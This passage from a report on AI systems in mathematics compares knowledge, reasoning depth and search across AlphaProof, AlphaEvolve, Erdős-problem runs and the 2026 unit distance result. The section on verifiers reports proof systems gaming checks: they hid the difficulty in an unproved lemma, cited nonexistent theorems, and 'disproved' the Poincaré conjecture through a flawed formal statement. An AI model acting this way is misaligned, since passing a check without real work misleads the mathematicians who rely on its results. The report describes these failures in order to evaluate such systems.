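The larger Qwen model's immediate answers were far better than the smaller one's, but it gained little from reasoning. QwQ, a reasoning model the same size as the larger Qwen model, gave slightly worse immediate answers but gained about eight points from reasoning. So greater size seems to add mostly knowledge, while training for reasoning mostly improves reasoning. The gains also varied by subject, as reasoning raised the average score of the 15 models by 19 points in mathematics but lowered it by 3 in political science.

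Subtracting one score from the other doesn't cleanly separate the abilities. A model that already answers 80% of the questions has less room to gain, which exaggerates the difference between the effects of size on knowledge and on reasoning. Much of the benefit of size also came from spoiling fewer correct answers. Reasoning led the smallest LLaMA model to replace 53% of its correct immediate answers with wrong ones, compared with 7% for the largest, while the share of wrong answers that they corrected differed by only nine points.

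Yang and colleagues also compared the models' internal states under the two instructions and concluded that knowledge sits mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found different internal patterns on tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning. They treat knowledge and reasoning as ends of a continuum, since most tasks need both, and make no claim about causes. A strict division by layer would also conflict with the finding that the small models trained on invented facts needed a second copy of some facts in their upper layers before they could combine them.

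### Reasoning in order to remember

Written reasoning can also help a model recall a single fact, even when there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, using two sets of 1,000 factual questions. One hop was enough for 90% of the questions in one set and all of those in the other. Reasoning raised accuracy on a single attempt, and the advantage often grew with more attempts. In one case, reasoning nearly doubled the chance of at least one right answer in many attempts. The more complex questions didn't benefit more than the simple ones.

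Gekhman and colleagues found two causes, one of which is the additional computation that reasoning provides. To test this, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. Accuracy on the harder set rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, even though the repeated sentence had no useful content. Writing the sentence only once helped less, and repeating it very many times lowered accuracy again.

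The other cause was the content of the reasoning. A model trying to recall something tends to write down related facts, which make the answer easier to retrieve. When the researchers extracted those facts, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off, most of the benefit remained. However, a false fact in the reasoning made a false answer more likely.

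*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia models had stored but couldn't retrieve. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that led up to it, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it. Two of the four questions reversed the fact. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

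GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known. The gap between storage and knowledge is partly due to the definitions, since a model had to succeed on either of two tasks for a fact to count as stored, but on all four for it to count as known. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question independently, it would pass all four only 66% of the time. But the failures were not random, since models stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them less often, with a difference that was often more than 25 percentage points.

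These results matter more for breadth than the factor analyses do. To connect distant fields, a model must recall a fact in a setting unlike the one where it learned it, which is where recall without reasoning is weakest. A model that writes down related facts until it recalls the right one is using a series of dependent steps to retrieve something it has already learned. Better serial reasoning can therefore improve breadth without adding knowledge. The usual way to isolate depth is to compare a model with and without a chain of thought, but this also changes how much the model can recall.

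### Separate at which level?

The two abilities are easiest to separate in tasks, where researchers can vary the length of a chain or, less cleanly, the distance between the facts. Serial depth and stored knowledge also vary separately across architectures and training methods. The linear models are the best evidence for this, and the comparison between Qwen and QwQ is weaker evidence. Among released models, the two abilities mostly rise together, so a model's general level predicts most of its scores.

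Almost none of this evidence tests breadth in the full sense of combining things a model learned separately. Breadth probably depends on depth more than the reverse. A model can add up a list of numbers without knowing anything about blood viscosity, but it may need to write out several steps before it recalls the right paper on fish oil. A direct test would take dozens of models released within a few months of one another and give them two sets of questions. One set would vary only the length of the chain, and the other would vary only how rarely the facts occur together. If the models' rankings on the two sets differed by more than chance, the abilities would be separate in models as well as in tasks.

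## How search-based mathematics systems divide the work

Breadth and depth are hard to separate inside a single model, but the designers of a mathematics system can assign them to different components. In the systems that Google DeepMind built between 2022 and 2025, a language model proposes ideas, a program carries out or checks the exact steps, and the process repeats many times. Newer systems use one general reasoning model for most of the work, which makes it harder to tell which ability produced a result.

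### AlphaGeometry: a model proposes points and an engine deduces

Many geometry proofs need a point or line that isn't in the original diagram. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, it helps to draw a line from the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner, which splits the triangle into matching halves. There are infinitely many points to choose from, and the rules of deduction don't specify which to add.

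AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, introduced, handles this in a loop:

1. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra until it reaches the conclusion or runs out of new statements. This step supplies the depth. Because the rules are exact, errors don't build up as the chain gets longer.
2. If the engine gets stuck, a language model proposes one new point. This step supplies an idea but hardly any breadth, since the model learned only geometry, from 100 million computer-generated theorems.
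3. The engine starts again with the larger diagram. The full system explores up to 512 promising sets of constructions side by side, which is search volume.

The test set was 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for high-school students.

| **Version** | **Problems solved** |
|---|---|
| **Engine alone** | 14 |
| **Engine with points proposed by GPT-4** | 15 |
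| **Engine with hand-written rules for adding points** | 18 |
| **AlphaGeometry, exploring 8 sets of constructions** | 21 |
| **AlphaGeometry, exploring 512** | 25 |

The engine solved almost half the problems by exact deduction alone. For the rest, the quality of the proposals mattered more than their number. The version with hand-written rules ran on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half to match AlphaGeometry's computation, but it solved fewer problems than AlphaGeometry did with a sixty-fourth of its usual search. GPT-4 has much broader knowledge than geometry, but its suggestions helped the engine solve only one more problem.

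*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* reports that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original AlphaGeometry. The newer system explored a wider range of constructions and shared results between parallel searches. Other parts of the system also changed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the wider search.

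### AlphaProof: tree search over proof steps

AlphaProof does the same kind of work in Lean, which covers much more of mathematics. A Lean proof is usually a series of tactics, commands that each carry out one step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how the system finds them:

1. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of the proof and suggests tactics. It also estimates how many steps remain. If the goal has split into parts, the estimate counts only the longest branch, which makes it an estimate of serial depth.
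2. Lean tries each tactic and rejects invalid ones, so a false step never enters the chain.
3. A tree search decides which partial proof to extend next. Here the system spends search volume to build depth.

A valid step may not lead to a proof, so the system has to search. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the network rates four tactics as plausible at each one. That gives 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences. If training narrows the choice to two tactics per step, about a million remain. AlphaProof learned to make better choices by attempting about 80 million Lean problems, which another model had translated from roughly a million problems in ordinary language. After this training, it solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 rounds of search per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search.

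For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on the problem at hand. A language model writes variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof practises on those with reinforcement learning. This raises its chance of choosing a useful step, whereas a longer search only gives it more tries. These were the results on past IMO problems outside geometry, with computation measured on Google's AI chips:

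| **Average computation per problem** | **Solved** |
|---|---|
| **Search for 2 minutes on one chip** | 33.2% |
| **Search for 12 chip-hours** | 43.7% |
| **Training on variants for 50 chip-days** | 53.9% |
| **Training on variants for 500 chip-days** | 58.3% |

Searching 360 times as long added about 10 percentage points. Training on variants added up to 15 more, but it used up to a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the variants from that of the extra computation.

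At the IMO in July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, after training on variants of each problem for two to three days. It failed to solve the other two, both in combinatorics. For problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

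### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: programs that evolve

Solving some open problems means finding an object instead of a proof, and a computer can measure how good each candidate is. One example is the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points, in a grid with three positions along each dimension, such that no three lie on a line. In two dimensions, the largest set contains four of the nine points. In eight dimensions, there are around 3^1,600 possibilities, far too many to try one by one.

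Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tackled this with FunSearch. They wrote a simple program that adds points one at a time in order of priority, and left the rule for setting priorities to the system:

1. The system picks two earlier rules, favouring those with high scores, and a language model writes a new one. Its knowledge of code makes its changes much more promising than random edits.
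2. An evaluator runs the new rule, discards it if it fails, and otherwise scores it by the size of the set it produces.
3. The new rule joins a pool from which the system draws later examples. The whole run used about a million samples from the model.

FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. It also improved a lower bound on how fast the largest sets grow, from a factor of 2.2180 per dimension to 2.2184. The researchers then noticed a symmetry in the winning program and used it to raise the bound further.

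FunSearch got its results mainly by trying a large number of candidate rules. The researchers chose a fast model over a better one, and they found that the results depended little on the choice of model, provided it had trained on enough code. A rule can descend from a long chain of earlier ones, but no model has to keep that chain correct, because the evaluator scores every new rule.

AlphaEvolve applied the same approach with a stronger model, Gemini, and programs that could be hundreds of lines long. Terence Tao and three colleagues began working with it in January 2025 and had tried it on 67 problems by late May. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 problems, matched them on 36, and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four, thought a specialist could have obtained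 any of these results in a few months. The team needed a day or two for each, although they weren't experts in many of the fields. This work shows breadth only in Tao's sense of covering many problems.

In October 2025, a group of mathematicians ran AlphaEvolve overnight on a problem about ways of reordering a set of items. Its search produced an example in about 50 lines of code. Jordan Ellenberg, one of the group, noticed that when the number of items is a power of two, the program shrinks to about five lines. People then had to recognize from those lines that a structure mathematicians had studied for decades contains high-dimensional cubes.

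### General models in simple loops

Evolution works best when nearly correct attempts score well. But a proof with one gap fails, which leaves an evolving system nothing to build on. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) presented AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system that addressed this by using language models to rank unfinished proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The full version combined these rankings with evolution, a general reasoning model and AlphaProof.

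By then general models had become much better at mathematics on their own. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the July 2025 IMO. OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits, whereas AlphaProof had needed days the year before.

Tsoukalas and colleagues tested how much of their system was necessary. In the basic version, Gemini 3.1 Pro edits a Lean proof, Lean reports the errors, and the model tries again. When a session ends without a proof, the model writes notes for the next session. The basic version settled all nine of the statements from Paul Erdős's problems that the full version had settled. It cost two to five times as much as the full version on two of the harder ones, but about half as much on most of the others.

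Neither AlphaProof's tree search alone nor the basic loop with smaller Gemini models settled any of the nine statements. So the loop needed a strong general model, though the experiment doesn't show whether breadth or depth made the difference. The comparison used only statements that the full version had already settled, which makes the basic version's perfect record more impressive.

In October, *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar loop in which the model can also look up theorems in Lean's library and try out fragments of a proof. With all the tools, Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 of 100 university competition problems. Without the tools for searching, testing and inspecting, it solved 49. Looking up theorems may therefore partly substitute for broad knowledge, because the model doesn't have to remember every relevant theorem.

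Checking also makes very long attempts possible. The loop's successful runs included one with 1,123 rounds of summarizing and continuing, and one with a proof of 7,124 lines. On five open Erdős problems, a single extended attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138. Matching that rate with groups of three separate attempts cost $202, although repeated attempts reached higher rates with larger budgets. The researchers excluded a sixth problem, on which all sixteen of the loop's attempts failed.

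Moalla and colleagues call this a trade-off between "depth" (longer attempts) and "breadth" (more attempts). But a 95-hour run, like a long chain of thought, may contain one long argument, many short ones, or both.

### A worked case: the zeros of the zeta function

The inputs where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one vertical line. In the summer of 2026 the hypothesis was still open, but mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of those zeros are on the line. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%.

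Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. The run went as follows:

1. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked.
2. Sumner told it to try again. Over a day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of short programs. They tested ideas numerically against known zeros and reviewed one another's work.
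3. Claude found the new bound while still working on the original task. It had copies look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. It also downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had published the result already.
4. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined the proof, and Claude worked with another employee on a version that Lean could check.

The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output. Sumner contributed mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

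The result combined existing lines of work. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros, but they assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Recent papers, one by Aryan and others by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, removed that assumption. Claude combined them with a paper that Bombieri published in 2000. Claude drew on several sources, but they were closely related, since all of them belong to the same area of number theory. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that the problem had needed a real new idea and that the result seemed to provide one.

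Depth seems to have mattered less in the finished proof. Anthropic describes the central step as writing down an inequality, and considers the main accompanying calculation unsurprising to specialists. Its mathematicians could also state the proof in a short note. The test in the first section is whether an expert who hears the connecting idea can complete the argument. By that test, finding the combination was probably the harder part.

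Search volume clearly played a part, but we can't tell from one run how much was necessary. A single copy of Claude might have found the combination, or 60 copies might usually miss it. Some of the search also went into finding a problem that Claude could solve. All 650 ideas in the first session failed on the hypothesis, and Claude succeeded on a related question instead. Maynard saw no path from these methods to the hypothesis itself.

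### Searching across a list of problems

A system can also try many problems and solve the few within its ability. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester made this easy by collecting Erdős's problems on a website, which listed 652 open ones in the summer of 2026. The problems vary widely in difficulty, and most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done comparatively well.

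| **Run** | **Attempted** | **Result** |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepMind, reported in January 2026** | 700 conjectures marked open | 4 solved, and old solutions found for 9 more |
| **AlphaProof Nexus, reported in May 2026** | 353 Erdős statements written in Lean | 9 settled |
| **AlphaProof Nexus, same report** | 492 conjectures about integer sequences | 44 proved |
| **GPT-6 Astra, reported in September 2026** | 68 conjectures chosen as difficult and interesting | 2 settled within $300 each, 5 after further attempts |

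*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the January result of 13 out of 700 mixes new solutions with old ones that the system had found in the literature, so it isn't a proof rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 had already located published solutions to ten supposedly open problems, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Finding a forgotten paper saves mathematicians wasted effort but requires no new proof.

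The two capabilities are also easy to confuse. On Christmas Day 2025, two amateurs using GPT-5.2 announced a solution to Problem 333. Within hours, Quanta Magazine reports, another user found that Erdős had solved it in a 1977 paper. Problem 397, another early success, turned out to have appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test. For Problem 728, however, GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an argument that another AI system, Aristotle, turned into a Lean proof on 6 January. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognized Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution known.

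Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that the nine successes in May were statements from seven problems, and that the system unambiguously resolved four of those problems. For the other three, it settled some parts, a variant, or one reading of an unclear question. DeepMind's figure of a few hundred dollars per problem leaves out what the company spent on statements the system failed to settle.

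Adamczewski and Bloom's own test shows how much such omissions can matter. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures in advance, and five models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 per attempt. Only GPT-6 Astra settled any, and its two successful attempts cost $218 and $247. At $300 each, 68 attempts come to about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, so anyone who saw only the successes would underestimate the cost per solution by a factor of about 40.

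The researchers then made further attempts with varying budgets and settings, bringing the total cost to more than $220,000. Astra succeeded in all six attempts at one conjecture and all four attempts at another, and it settled three more in only some attempts. It failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures. The formula for pass@k assumes the same chance of success on every attempt, but the chance differed greatly between conjectures. Repetition helped mainly with the three that Astra settled only sometimes.

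Tao has described the public record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The missing failures make the published proofs a poor guide to how a system would do on the next problem, though they don't make the proofs any less correct. The record is also uneven across fields. In a sample of 50 AI-assisted claims about open problems, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found that 14 concerned Erdős problems. Some of that concentration is probably because Erdős problems are conveniently collected in a list.

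### What a reliable verifier changes

Every extra attempt must be checked, so search is practical only if checking takes little effort. For the January run, human experts had to judge the candidate solutions. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that of 200 candidates they graded, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct". That is 13 candidates, or about one in 15. With Lean, the experts would need to look only at proofs that had already passed Lean's check.

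Lean also helps before a proof is complete. It shows where an argument fails and lets the model keep the parts that work, so an attempt can grow long without accumulating hidden errors. Because Lean flags every unproved lemma, it also catches gaps that a tired reader might accept. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined AlphaProof Nexus's best failed attempts, they found that the system often moved the whole difficulty into an unproved lemma that restated the problem in other words. In other attempts, it relied on supposedly published theorems that didn't exist.

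Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended question. The loop that Moalla and colleagues tested "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, a proven theorem, because the Lean version lacked a necessary condition. Heavy search makes such accidents more likely, since exploiting a flaw in the statement is often the easiest way to get a proof. For the integer sequences, DeepMind required the system to first prove that each formal definition gave the correct opening terms. People still checked the proved statements by hand, which is much less work than checking the proofs.

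Without a formal verifier, the speed of the search depends on how fast a person can check the proofs. In October 2025 the mathematician Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to work on whether a widely used optimization method always converges, a question that had been open since 1983. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps, and Ryu picked out the correct parts and fed them back. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and a full proof a few days later. Running a thousand attempts in parallel wouldn't have helped him much, because he had to read each one.

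Ryu had the expertise to do this, but many users don't. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI system wrote and checked, and that no human has read or ever will read.

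## What the mathematical proofs of 2026 drew on

The unit distance counterexample is the easiest AI proof to trace to its origins, because the specialists who checked it also discussed why people had missed it. OpenAI's internal model produced the mathematics in one go, without human help, and people then used the coding agent Codex to improve the write-up. Alon, Bloom and seven colleagues (2026) gave a shorter version of the proof and added their comments in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

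### Erdős's grid

The problem is to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős took a square grid, picked a distance that occurs very often in it, and rescaled the grid so that this distance became 1.

Two grid points are √m apart if the squares of their horizontal and vertical offsets add up to m. A point therefore has many partners at that distance if m is a sum of two squares in many ways. The best ingredients for m are primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4:

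| **m** | **Ways to write m as a sum of two squares** | **Partners of a point far from the edge** |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 1² + 2² | 8 |
| **5 × 13 = 65** | 1² + 8², 4² + 7² | 16 |
| **5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105** | 4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31², 23² + 24² | 32 |
| **5 × 13 × 17 × 29 = 32,045** | eight ways | 64 |

Each new prime doubles the number of partners, but it also multiplies m by a larger factor each time, and the grid needs roughly m points for the distance to fit. So the number of partners grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do better than this kind of growth. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is much higher, about n^(1/3) partners per point.

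### Keeping the primes and changing the number system

A grid point (a, b) can stand for the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 and 17 split in the same way. To build a number of size √m, Erdős had to choose one factor from each pair, and these choices cause the doubling in the table. Each prime gives only one pair, so he needed more primes to get more choices.

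Larger number systems, called number fields, contain the roots of other equations as well. A field's degree is the number of coordinates needed to describe one of its elements, which is 2 for the system behind Erdős's grid. In a suitable field of degree 2f, a single prime can split into f pairs of factors, giving f choices. OpenAI's model used a fixed set of primes in fields of increasing degree, whereas Erdős used more and more primes in one field.

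In the simplified version by Alon and colleagues, the prime 101 is enough:

1. They take a sequence of ever larger fields in which 101 splits as far as possible.
2. For each of the f pairs of factors, they share out a fixed power k between the two. There are k + 1 ways to do this for each pair, so there are (k + 1)^f combinations.
3. Some combinations don't correspond to any number in the field, and the points available for building the set get sparser as the field grows. These losses could cancel the whole gain. But a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich supplies fields in which the losses are at most C^f for some fixed C, so a large enough k outweighs them and leaves many numbers of size exactly 1.
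4. They fill a bounded region with points from the field and flatten it onto the plane. Adding one of the numbers of size 1 to a point gives another point exactly one unit away.

If the number of points n grows like B^f and the number of partners per point grows like A^f, with A greater than 1, then each point has about n^(log A / log B) partners. This is a fixed power of n, so the conjecture is false. The power is tiny in this version, where the number of unit distances grows as n^(1 + 6 × 10^−38). *A Discovery by Accident?* reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. Even then, n^0.014 is only about 1.2 for a million points, so the new construction overtakes Erdős's grid only for enormous sets.

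### Why people had missed it

Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about this problem. Thomas Bloom had put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems on 16 April, partly to correct the impression that AI had been solving only trivial ones, and he didn't expect an answer a month later. He thinks that people missed the construction because finding it took a good mathematician who met four conditions:

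- spending a lot of time on the problem at all
- seriously trying to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős always said that he believed it
- expecting other number fields to be worth a long exploration
- knowing enough class field theory, the relevant part of number theory, to recognize that existing theorems could finish the job.

Only the last condition concerns breadth of knowledge. The other three concern where a mathematician puts effort, and a model meets them easily because it can work on any problem for as long as its owner will pay. Bloom credits both the model's patience and its familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

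Jacob Tsimerman came close to meeting all four. At another mathematician's suggestion, he had briefly looked for a counterexample using number fields, but he kept their degree bounded. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but found the idea "very scary" because there are many parameters to balance and such attempts often fail after a great deal of work. He suggests that AI may have an advantage because it can persist with such attempts for longer without getting overwhelmed.

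Sawin identified a mathematical reason why someone might give up early. Replacing Erdős's number system with any other fixed field of this kind and letting the primes grow gives Erdős's bound again. The bound improves only when the primes stay fixed and the degree increases without limit. A mathematician who tried degree 4 and then degree 6 would therefore have seen no sign that higher degrees help.

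Arul Shankar reports that most of the model's chain of thought was devoted to building a counterexample rather than proving the conjecture. The model went quickly through many ideas from many areas of mathematics, and once it reached the crucial one, it worked towards the proof methodically. The single run therefore contained a good deal of search as well as a sustained argument. Shankar considers the idea behind the result original and ingenious, and thinks the model did more than assist mathematicians.

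Melanie Matchett Wood is more cautious. She believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier and asked them to find a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. Her claim can't be tested now, and Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious. His attempt is some evidence against Wood's view, though he was one person working briefly. Wood also points out that a published success leaves out the times an AI claimed a proof and was wrong.

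The proof clearly drew on existing work. Alon and colleagues trace its main ideas to three groups of earlier papers, and Victor Wang thinks the chain of thought indicates that the model used one of them, by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. The connection between this theory and unit distances was new. Since the finished argument takes only a few pages for a reader with some graduate-level number theory, the proof is much stronger evidence that the model can combine distant knowledge than that it can reason in long chains.

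### Hint length

The mathematician Timothy Gowers at first mistakenly thought that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world and was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had disproved it. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

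To make this contrast more precise, he used "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", an informal measure of difficulty that he and his colleagues at Cambridge had been discussing. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest series of hints from which experts could reconstruct a proof. He imagines a book that translates sequences of bits into hints and gives the most frequently useful hints the shortest codes, so "Look for a counterexample" might take a single bit.

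Someone without the hints could try every sequence of k bits, so Gowers puts the difficulty at something like

2^k + t

where t is the time it takes to reconstruct the proof from the right hints. He notes that this ignores the time needed to explore the wrong ones, which a better formula would include. But even the simple version shows how quickly the cost of searching rises. The last column assumes that each try costs one cent.

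| **Length of the hints** | **Number of tries** | **Cost** |
|---|---|---|
| **10 bits** | about 1,000 | $10 |
| **20 bits** | about 1 million | $10,000 |
| **30 bits** | about 1 billion | $11 million |
| **40 bits** | about 1.1 trillion | $11 billion |

Even if computing became a hundred times cheaper, the search would extend by fewer than seven bits. Brute search can therefore find a proof only if its hints are short.

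The formula also suggests how the three quantities in this report are related, although Gowers doesn't put it this way. Search volume provides the 2^k tries. Serial depth matters for t, because the solver still has to carry out the argument after getting the hints. Breadth reduces k, because a solver who already associates two fields needs no hint to connect them. Hint length therefore depends on the solver as well as the proof, and a model that knows far more than any one person may need fewer bits than the experts do.

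For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggests hints along these lines:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalize the algebraic structure behind Erdős's grid.
3. Use a sequence of number fields of increasing degree, but keep the size of the primes bounded.

The first hint carries more than one bit because it is surprising. If experts thought the conjecture had a 5% chance of being false, for example, learning that it was false would give them log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. The third hint came from Sawin, who thought it would have helped a lot but probably wouldn't have reduced the rest to an exercise. Tsimerman's attempt fits that estimate, since he effectively had the first two hints and still didn't find the construction.

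The total still seems fairly short to Gowers, because most of the ideas were already in the literature. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related problem, about how few different distances n points can have, would need much longer hints, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the question. He calls this speculation, and nobody has measured the hint length of either proof. He would still have recommended the unit distance paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation, and he bet that AI would soon solve problems that are harder to explain away.

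### Examples, theorems and pruning

That bet proved right within three months. Around the start of August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, including the first example of a non-sofic group (a group that finite structures can't approximate in a certain sense). A few days later, Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were answered by an example or a counterexample.

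Gowers thinks that models are good at certain methods of discovery, and that these methods happen to suit many searches for examples. His reason is that logical form alone doesn't explain the pattern. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, this means that some number N exists beyond which the property always holds, but nobody would call N an example that Vinogradov found. Ordinary proofs also involve searching for things, such as a useful intermediate statement.

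Some of the methods need wide knowledge and many attempts, but little judgement. A solver can test a stock of standard examples, pick an object at random and show that it probably works, or build an object in stages, fixing one requirement at a time. Other methods depend on judging whether an approach is making progress. For instance, a mathematician may start proving things about an unspecified object and work out from the proof what properties it must have. Gowers thought it at least possible that people would sometimes have an advantage with such methods, although he expected models to catch up soon.

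He calls this judgement "nose", and its main use is to prune a search, as AlphaProof's network does when it narrows the choice of tactics. In a 20-step proof, cutting the plausible moves from four per step to two shortens the hints from 40 bits to 20. Pruning therefore helps more the deeper the search goes, and on a deep enough problem, extra speed can't make up for the lack of it.

Gowers's evidence that models lacked this judgement came mostly from his own conversations with GPT-5.6 Pro. When it failed to solve a problem, it often reported having reduced the problem to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but after five such reports there had been no real progress. He suggested two reasons why the skill might be slow to develop. Published proofs rarely include dead ends, so training data contain few examples of choosing between directions. And a model with the capacity to explore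 bad directions gains little by avoiding them. He proposed penalizing models in training for exploring too many.

These were impressions of one model at one moment, and Gowers expected the essay to become outdated quickly. He also said that a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap set problem would change his mind. That solution far surpassed all previous bounds by a method he had never considered, and it prompted a burst of work by people trying to understand it.

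### Tao's division of labour

In March 2026, Terence Tao said that AI excels at breadth and human experts at depth. His view resembles Gowers's, although by breadth Tao means covering many problems of moderate difficulty. By depth he means long work on a single hard problem, where each piece of partial progress supports the next. Such work requires serial reasoning, but also inventing new techniques and judging which partial results are worth keeping.

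On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres high in a dark mountain range. They can clear low walls that people can't, but they can't grab a ledge halfway up a cliff and jump again. He said that papers in the top journals typically solve a problem by using existing methods for the first 80% and a new one for the last 20%, and he hadn't yet seen AI supply the last part. He also predicted that some AI might get lucky on a famous problem by finding a "backdoor" everyone else had missed. Two months later, the unit distance counterexample nearly fit that description.

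The same month, Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, wrote that a completely autonomous AI still could not resolve deep conjectures. They described human and artificial intelligence as different and complementary, but did not divide the work into breadth and depth. They also warned of "odorless" proofs, which are formally correct but explain little about why the result is true or where else the method might work.

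If these views still held in the autumn, AI should still have been best at finding examples, and its proofs should have had short hints and needed little cumulative work. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in early October, which put these views to the test. Several of the most important results were theorems.

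### Siegel zeros: a proof that shrank to three pages

One of OpenAI's results rules out Landau-Siegel zeros, which number theorists had been unable to exclude for decades. These would be zeros of L-functions, relatives of the Riemann zeta function that describe how primes interact with other numbers. Under the generalized Riemann hypothesis, an L-function is zero only at inputs whose real part is 1/2, apart from some trivial exceptions. A Landau-Siegel zero would violate the hypothesis about as badly as possible, because it would lie on the real line very close to 1.

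Within about a month, mathematicians had made the proof much simpler. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Ben Green of Oxford worked out an elegant version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and claimed "no human originality" for it. Others used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to refine it further. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, was trying to use more elementary classical tools, not to shorten the proof, but his version came to three pages.

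The proof is three pages of classical argument. This is strong evidence that it doesn't need a long chain of steps, and it also means that specialists already had most of the tools. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who had spent decades on the problem, said that seeing the proof was emotional, in some ways more so than seeing OpenAI's other big result on L-functions that month.

It is less clear that the hints were short. The three pages are a sufficient hint, but they contain thousands of bits even after compression, so they set only a very loose upper limit on the hint's length. If ten bits had been enough, the experts would probably have found the answer by chance during those decades. More likely, they considered the key idea too unpromising to try. Gowers's measure would count such an idea as a surprising hint, and therefore a longer one.

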